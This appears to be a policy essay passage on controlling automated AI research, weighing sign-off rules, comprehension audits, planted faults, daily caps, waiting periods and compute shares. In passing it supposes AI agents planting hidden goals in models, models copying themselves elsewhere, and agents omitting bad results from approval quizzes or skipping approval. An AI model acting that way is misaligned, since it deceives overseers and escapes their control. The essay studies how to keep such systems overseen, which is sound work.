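Drug law includes one approval that comes during research. Before a company first tests a new drug on people, it must send the FDA its plan and wait 30 days. It can then start unless the agency objects. This suits clinical trials because they follow a written plan for months. The comparison is useful for a large training run, which is similar enough to a trial, but not for thousands of small experiments that agents design as they go.

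A 30-day wait adds less than 1% to a ten-year drug project, but it would make an 18-day model cycle more than two and a half times as long.

Mistakes are also easier to find in the other fields than in AI research. A bad software change usually causes visible problems within hours, investigators work out why an aircraft crashed, and even drug side effects tend to emerge after some years of use. Regulators can then check who approved what. If an AI agent gave a model a hidden goal, the model might perform well for a long time, and nobody would count the approval as a mistake.

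Finally, software teams can often undo a bad change. DORA's elite performers typically restored service in less than an hour, so a board that delayed each of their changes by a week would be worthwhile only if it prevented very serious outages. A lab can also delete a flawed model, but not if the model has already copied itself elsewhere. If the model has helped to train its successor, the lab may have to discard both.

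## What would make a sign-off rule hold, and what are the alternatives?

On the 737 MAX, Boeing collected every required signature while doing most of the checking itself. An AI lab could likewise obey a sign-off rule while arranging its work so that it needed few signatures and got each one quickly.

### Four ways to comply without slowing down

Suppose a law requires a qualified employee to approve any significant change to a lab's training methods before it is made. The lab could bundle 300 changes into one request that needs a single signature. It could issue a standing approval, such as letting agents run any experiment in a research programme until June. It could define a "significant" change as a training run above a certain amount of computing power, then split a large run into two that each use just less than that amount. Or it could let the team that wants the approval choose the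 approver, who would probably be a colleague with the same deadline.

A law would have to limit these practices rather than ban them, because each has a good use. A reviewer can't judge a set of practice problems without seeing the program that grades them, so the two belong in one request. A standing approval suits routine repairs, such as the 800 fixes that Claude made for one class of error. Thresholds keep small experiments out of the review queue, and colleagues understand the work they review better than outsiders do.

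| Way to comply quickly | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bundling many changes into one request | One request per purpose, with a limit on its size | More requests, and arguments about which changes belong together |
| Standing approvals | An expiry date, a ceiling on computing power, and fresh approval when the plan changes | Agents stop whenever an approval lapses or an early result changes the plan |
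| A narrow definition of "significant" | A regulator sets the threshold, adds related runs together and fines labs that misclassify them | Some harmless work has to wait for approval |
| Approvers chosen by the team | Somebody outside the team appoints them and decides their pay | Approvers know less about the work and take longer to review it |

Bodkin and colleagues propose reviewing work by "contribution", which they define by purpose and effect rather than size. A new dataset, a change to the training recipe, or a finished experiment and its conclusions would each count as one contribution, even if it took hundreds of pull requests or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it. Under this definition, a lab could not bundle unrelated changes under one signature or split a single change into pieces too small to need one.

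Deciding what is "significant" is harder. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period that would cover a family of models as soon as any saved version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Developers who wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. This threshold would rise as models improved, whereas one based on a fixed amount of computing power would soon be out of date. But somebody would still have to decide what "substantially" means. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom warned that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it.

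All four remedies slow research because they bring back waiting or reading that the lab had avoided. They may also stop more bad steps, depending on how approvers use the extra time.

### An AI that quizzes its approver

One way to make approvers examine a request is to test whether they understand it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), that the AI could do this itself. He proposed building advanced systems with a "leash", a limit on their autonomy that they would enforce themselves. Before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing somebody, the AI would have to ask a person for approval. That person would need to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, so the AI might have to teach her the background first and perhaps give her a quiz.

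The idea has a practical advantage over most tests of approvers, because the AI has access to its own plans and can explain them at any hour. Schulman thought developers could start at once with simple cases, such as an assistant that asks before spending money or giving a password to another website. He considered the full version challenging but feasible with the alignment methods of the time.

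However, the AI requesting approval would also write the quiz. If an agent left its worst test result out of the lesson, the quiz would not cover it either, and the approver could get full marks without knowing about it. An agent with goals of its own could also decide that an action was too minor to need approval. A lab could reduce the first problem by having a different model write the quiz from the original files, although two models from the same developer may miss the same problems.

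Schulman called his own proposal "deeply flawed" and predicted "a lot of pressure to get rid of this, because it'll slow things down". The pressure would grow as research sped up, because each lesson and quiz would hold back more work. He was more worried that regulators, once involved, would stop AI from doing work it should do. His example was the New York subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied to keep them. If every occupation won similar protection, society would lose many of AI's benefits.

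### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose that people ask the questions instead. In their proposed comprehension audits, independent auditors work inside a lab for months and follow its research. They choose some contributions at random and others because the records suggest that nobody looked at them closely. They study the code, plans and results without telling the people responsible, then call those people to a meeting at short notice so that they don't have time to learn what they should already know.

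The meeting resembles a doctoral oral exam and might last up to 90 minutes. The auditors question the core contributors, the people responsible for the work. The lab decides who attends, but the auditors can call in others and can disregard anyone who played no real part. Contributors may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or compose answers. At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work.

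How much they have to know depends on the subject, in three tiers:

- Deep understanding covers the design of the system, how the software behaves, and the process by which the team reached its decisions.
- Familiarity is enough for the main findings and the analysis of results.
- Limited understanding is acceptable for the inner workings of models and the root causes of their behaviour, where contributors need to know only what is generally known in the industry.

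The lowest tier keeps the test realistic, since nobody can yet fully explain why a large model behaves as it does. But it could also miss the most serious kind of failure, because a team could explain every part of a training run and pass even if the run had given the model a hidden goal.

A contribution can pass, pass conditionally or fail. A conditional pass is for gaps in less important areas, or for knowledge the team lost when somebody left, and the team must fix these by a deadline. A single critical gap means the contribution fails. The contributors must then stop developing the work, and the lab must hold back every system that depends on it, including for internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything, and the lab must withdraw systems it has already released. If the meeting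 does not take place in time, the same halt applies until it does. Teams can appeal, but the halt stays in force during the appeal.

Stopping internal use matters most for recursive self-improvement. The audits don't assess whether the work is wise. Bodkin and colleagues describe a fictional team that took a shortcut to meet a deadline and still passed its audit, because its members understood the system, including the part they had put off.

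#### How many audits a lab would need

A lab cannot audit everything, so the scheme depends on sampling. Suppose a share f of contributions would fail if somebody audited them. One randomly chosen audit misses the problem with probability 1 − f. If the audits are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, which gives:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, the probability that 17 audits find no failures is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.0075, so the chance of finding at least one is 99.2%. With 16 audits the chance is just under 99%, so 17 is the smallest number that reaches 99%.

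| Share of contributions that would fail | Chance that 17 audits find at least one failure | Audits needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99% | 17 |
| 10% | 83% | 44 |
| 5% | 58% | 90 |
| 1% | 16% | 459 |

Bodkin and colleagues suggest 17 audits a quarter as a modest budget. That many would reveal a lab where people had widely lost track of their own work, which is the problem the audits are meant to detect, but would seldom catch an isolated case. If one contribution in 1,000 contained sabotage, 17 random audits would have less than a 2% chance of even examining it. The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they examine. If they recognised only half, the chance of finding one in the first row would fall from 99% to about 90%.

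No lab has piloted comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over about three months. It would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the lab's, not counting the auditors' training and access. No halts would be binding. The pilot could show what resources the audits require and whether two auditors give the same grades. But if the auditors found no gaps, nobody would know whether the staff understood their work or the questions were too easy.

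At those rates, each audit takes about 45 hours of auditors' time and seven hours of the lab's. A lab with 1,000 contributions a quarter would need nearly 90 full-time auditors to examine them all, but auditing a sample of a few dozen would barely slow the lab down, except where a team failed its audit.

The larger burden would be studying work that researchers would otherwise have left to agents. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post by the audit paper's lead author, models researchers as dividing their time among implementing ideas, judging experiments and overseeing agents. Requiring human accountability and understanding adds to this work. If researchers' time is scarce, they will run fewer experiments or judge them less carefully. But a team that understands its results may waste fewer experiments.

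Independence may be as hard to secure as it would be for the private auditors in OpenAI's blueprint. Bodkin and colleagues consider mandatory outside audits a strong safeguard if the lab does not choose the auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither promise includes testing what the staff understand.

### Planted faults and minimum review times

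Planting faults in requests tests the approvers, whereas audits test the people who did the work. Suppose 500 approvers each make eight decisions a day, and one request in 50 contains a planted fault. That gives the lab 400 results in a five-day week. If approvers catch 80% of the faults, one week's results are enough to estimate the overall catch rate to within about four percentage points. But each approver sees only about 40 planted faults a year, so the lab would learn that its review was failing much sooner than it would learn which approvers were responsible.

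A law could require a minimum catch rate for planted faults and suspend some kinds of approval when a lab fell below it. Someone outside the lab would have to choose the faults, because a lab that wrote its own test could make it easy. The faults would need to vary and include misleading summaries and missing results as well as broken code. The lab would have to remove every planted fault after the decision, or one the approver missed could end up in a real training run. The lab would also have to count the sound requests that approvers refused, because an approver could catch every fault by refusing every request.

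Planting faults in 2% of requests takes only about 2% of the approvers' time, so it adds little delay by itself. But if the approvers miss too many of the faults, the lab has to hire more approvers or give each request more time.

A minimum review time is easier to enforce, because software can refuse a signature until the file has been open for, say, 30 minutes. This would prevent 1.2-second sign-offs like those reported at Cigna, but approvers could do other work while they waited. A single minimum for every file would also be too long for a corrected typo and too short for a training plan. A minimum time works best alongside planted faults, which show whether approvers use the time to read.

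### Independent approvers

To protect approvers from the kind of pressure Boeing's engineers reported, a law could have a safety department, a regulator or an outside firm appoint them, and could keep the research team out of decisions about their pay and promotion. But a safety department still belongs to the company, a regulator may be unable to match the labs' salaries, and outsiders need time to learn a lab's systems. Bodkin and colleagues allow about two weeks to train their auditors, and would rotate them so that they don't grow too close to one team.

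*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in early 2026, argues for having private firms audit AI labs under government supervision, much as accounting firms audit company finances. The firms would first check whether labs keep their published safety promises. The essay roughly estimates, with the help of an AI model, that financial audit fees average less than 0.1% of a public company's revenue. It concedes that the industry could capture the firms, that their fees could keep new companies out of the market, and that the audits could turn into box-checking. An approver from such a firm who had to decide before each step went ahead would need much closer access than a yearly audit provides.

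### A daily cap

None of these measures stops a lab from giving each approver more requests than she can examine, but a daily cap on approvals would. If a law limited each person to eight approvals a day, she would have about an hour for each request, and 500 approvers could pass 4,000 a day.

The cap limits how many requests the lab can carry out each day, however many its agents submit. If they submit 10,000 a day, the lab can carry out 4,000 and the other 6,000 go unanswered, which leaves a backlog of 30,000 after a five-day week. If better agents then submit 20,000 a day, the lab can still carry out only 4,000. The cap also means the lab gains nothing if approvers respond to a growing queue by reading less, as reviewers of open-source AI projects seem to have done.

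A lab could raise its limit by hiring more approvers. It would need 1,250 for 10,000 requests a day and 2,500 for 20,000. A cap per person therefore works partly by making speed more expensive, which a rich company can afford as long as it can find qualified people. Legislators who wanted a firm limit would have to cap total approvals as well.

The lab could also make each request bigger. A request that bundled 300 typical changes of 66 lines each would count as one decision, but it would take about 100 hours to read at 200 lines an hour, the rate Kemerer and Paulk tested. A cap on decisions therefore also needs a limit on the size of each request, and experiments and datasets have no obvious equivalent of lines of code.

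Approvers under a cap can still rubber-stamp. If each of the 500 signs eight requests without reading them, the lab moves at the same speed as if they had spent an hour examining each one. So a legislature that mainly wants slower research could get it without approvers.

### Waiting periods

The simplest alternative is to make labs wait before they use a new model to build the next one. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests allowing only models trained at least nine months earlier to do AI research or assist with it. The public would then often get a model before its developer could use it for research. At present, AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them, according to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

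The nine-month lag would slow research most when progress was fastest, because a nine-month-old model would then be furthest behind the newest one. People who doubt that AI will improve rapidly should therefore expect the rule to slow research only a little. The lag would also postpone the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor's goals.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a similar but much shorter wait. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five principles for legislation: speed limits against full recursive self-improvement, risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the pace of the most advanced models. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has so far adopted 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026).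 He said the company might lengthen its wait over time. Safety and security staff can use the new model in the meantime, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

Making labs wait before using a new model would have less effect than it sounds. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37, because research continued with the best model already in use, which was only slightly behind. Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two" in his first essay on pacing. The results depend on the model's assumptions about how much AI will speed up research, but the reasoning is sound. METR found, according to the Straits Times, that Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast with AI's help.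 A lab that lost all of that help would still move at about half speed, and a lab that has to wait loses only the difference between its newest model and the previous one.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a far more dangerous level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add up to 84 days, even if all other work stopped during every wait.

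Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei called this "very substantial in a race" between companies rarely more than a few months apart. A sign-off rule with six three-day approvals per model would add 18 days, less than half the length of that delay.

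A waiting period alone causes delay but screens nothing out, like the Friday committee. It can do more if people use the time for tests. Under annawang's proposal, a developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each saved version of a model, to prove which version it was testing. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, perhaps ten days at first and up to 90 later. An auditor could release a version early to deal with an emergency. Training could continue throughout, because a rule that also stopped training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

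Sign-off would fit well into such a period. If a person had to approve the model's internal use at the end of a 60-day wait, her review would add no further delay, and she would have two months of test results to read. She could also block the model's use, which a waiting period alone would only delay.

### Shares of computing power

A government could instead limit the computing power that labs use to make models more capable. The AI Futures Project suggests that labs devote at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, which would leave at most 5% for improving capabilities. In an emergency, the customers' share could rise to 100%, which would amount to a pause. The group recommends adopting either these minimum shares or the nine-month lag, but not both.

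Safety research and capability research overlap, so a lab could label almost anything as safety. To discourage this, the group would make labs publish the code and results of work done with the safety share, with a few exceptions. A lab that used this share to make its models more capable would then pay for all the work and give its competitors the benefit. But labs might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would therefore start with a minimum share of about 5% and raise it if the research proved worthwhile.

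Fixed shares also slow research at the wrong time. By the AI Futures Project's own account, most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak, when it is worth least. The nine-month lag is better timed, because progress is faster early on and slower later.

The source of the computing power for safety research matters too. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe, shifting more computing power from customers to safety research early reduces the chance to 51%. Where the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cut capability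 research, so in this model nearly all the gain in safety comes without slowing that research. This depends on more computing power reliably producing useful safety knowledge, which nobody has shown for systems much more capable than today's.

### Thresholds that trigger a response

The Institute for Progress would wait for clearer evidence of danger before imposing restrictions. It proposes that CAISI work with companies and outside experts to write guidelines specifying which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks, and the threshold at which the government should act on each. If a lab crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips from the risky research to safety work, protection against AI-enabled attacks, or wider use of existing models. The guidelines would also specify how much human oversight automated research needs, so crossing a threshold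 could trigger a sign-off rule.

The plan has few downsides if rapid self-improvement never happens. It could also win support from people who disagree about the future, since those who expect slow progress should also expect labs never to reach the thresholds. But somebody has to set the thresholds in time. The institute leaves the specific numbers to CAISI. It also asks how much time policymakers would have to make a decision if progress remained exponential.

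The AI Futures Project's ideal is a stricter form of this idea. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a monthly limit on that risk. The group's illustrative limit is about 1% a month for each of three companies, which would bring the combined risk to roughly 40% after 17 months. The group concedes that this limit is enormously high, but thinks that full-speed development could be worse. The plan also still relies on human judgement, because an assessor under pressure from a company could report a risk just under the limit, such as 0.9%, as easily as an engineer could click "approve".

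| Plan | What it restricts | What somebody has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-month lag (AI Futures Project) | Use of newer models for AI research | Which model did the work, and whether the work was AI research |
| Computing shares (AI Futures Project) | Computing power for improving capabilities | How the lab used its chips, and whether it published its safety work |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days (Amodei) | Early use of a new model to improve the next one | When training ended, and what the lab then used the model for |
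| Conditional thresholds (Institute for Progress) | Nothing until a lab crosses a threshold | Whether a lab has crossed it |

### Objections to the alternatives

#### Lost benefits

The Institute for Progress warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new cures for diseases. This objection is strongest against a general pause or a long lag. It is weaker against computing shares that favour customers, since people could use existing models more while new ones arrived later. It also applies to sign-off, which would hold up useful changes along with dangerous ones. But Fist and Khan say that governments with no plan may respond to a crisis with something worse, such as a ban on new data centres, which would slow research and also stop people from using AI for other purposes.

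#### Foreign competitors

American companies can slow down only so much before they lose their lead over China. The AI Futures Project puts their raw lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American research stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. Slowing down would give Chinese companies less to copy and American companies more time to protect their models from theft.

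Amodei and Lifland draw opposite conclusions from the short American lead. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also thinks companies can make the risks very small with the right choices. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than that lead. He wants AI research paused as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a joint slowdown. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. A domestic rule could provide much of the time needed if alignment takes another year of work, but not if it takes ten.

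Sign-off on a few large steps would use up the lead slowly. At 18 days per model and two models a year, it would delay research by at most 36 days a year.

#### Disputes over what counts as AI research

A lag or a waiting period applies only to AI research, so an auditor has to tell which work counts as AI research. Suppose an engineer uses the newest model to make a monitoring system faster, and the same improvement also speeds up training. Anthropic's exemption for safety and security work would seem to allow this, but its rule against improving future models' capabilities could forbid it because of the effect on training. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make such distinctions with practice, but it would drop the exemptions if labs exploited them.

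Rules based on computing shares have a similar loophole. A lab could sell model access to an outside company, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The lab's chips would appear to be serving a customer while they helped to build the next model. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid labs from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Requiring sign-off on every code change, whatever its purpose, avoids this dispute.

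#### Regulators' competence

Hyperdimensional's essay argues that officials probably couldn't design safety standards for AI development that improve on what the labs already do, and would probably make things worse. The Institute for Progress agrees that the government lacks the institutions it needs, but says it should build them. The Institute wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year and to place staff inside the labs.

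Some plans require more skill from a regulator than others. To enforce a 60-day wait, officials need reliable records of when training ended and how the lab used the model. To enforce a risk threshold, they have to judge claims about systems that even the developers do not fully understand. A government could start with the waiting period if it distrusted its own judgement or if other people distrusted the government. The AI Futures Project points out that officials could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company they disliked, while a fixed limit on computing power would apply equally to every leading lab.
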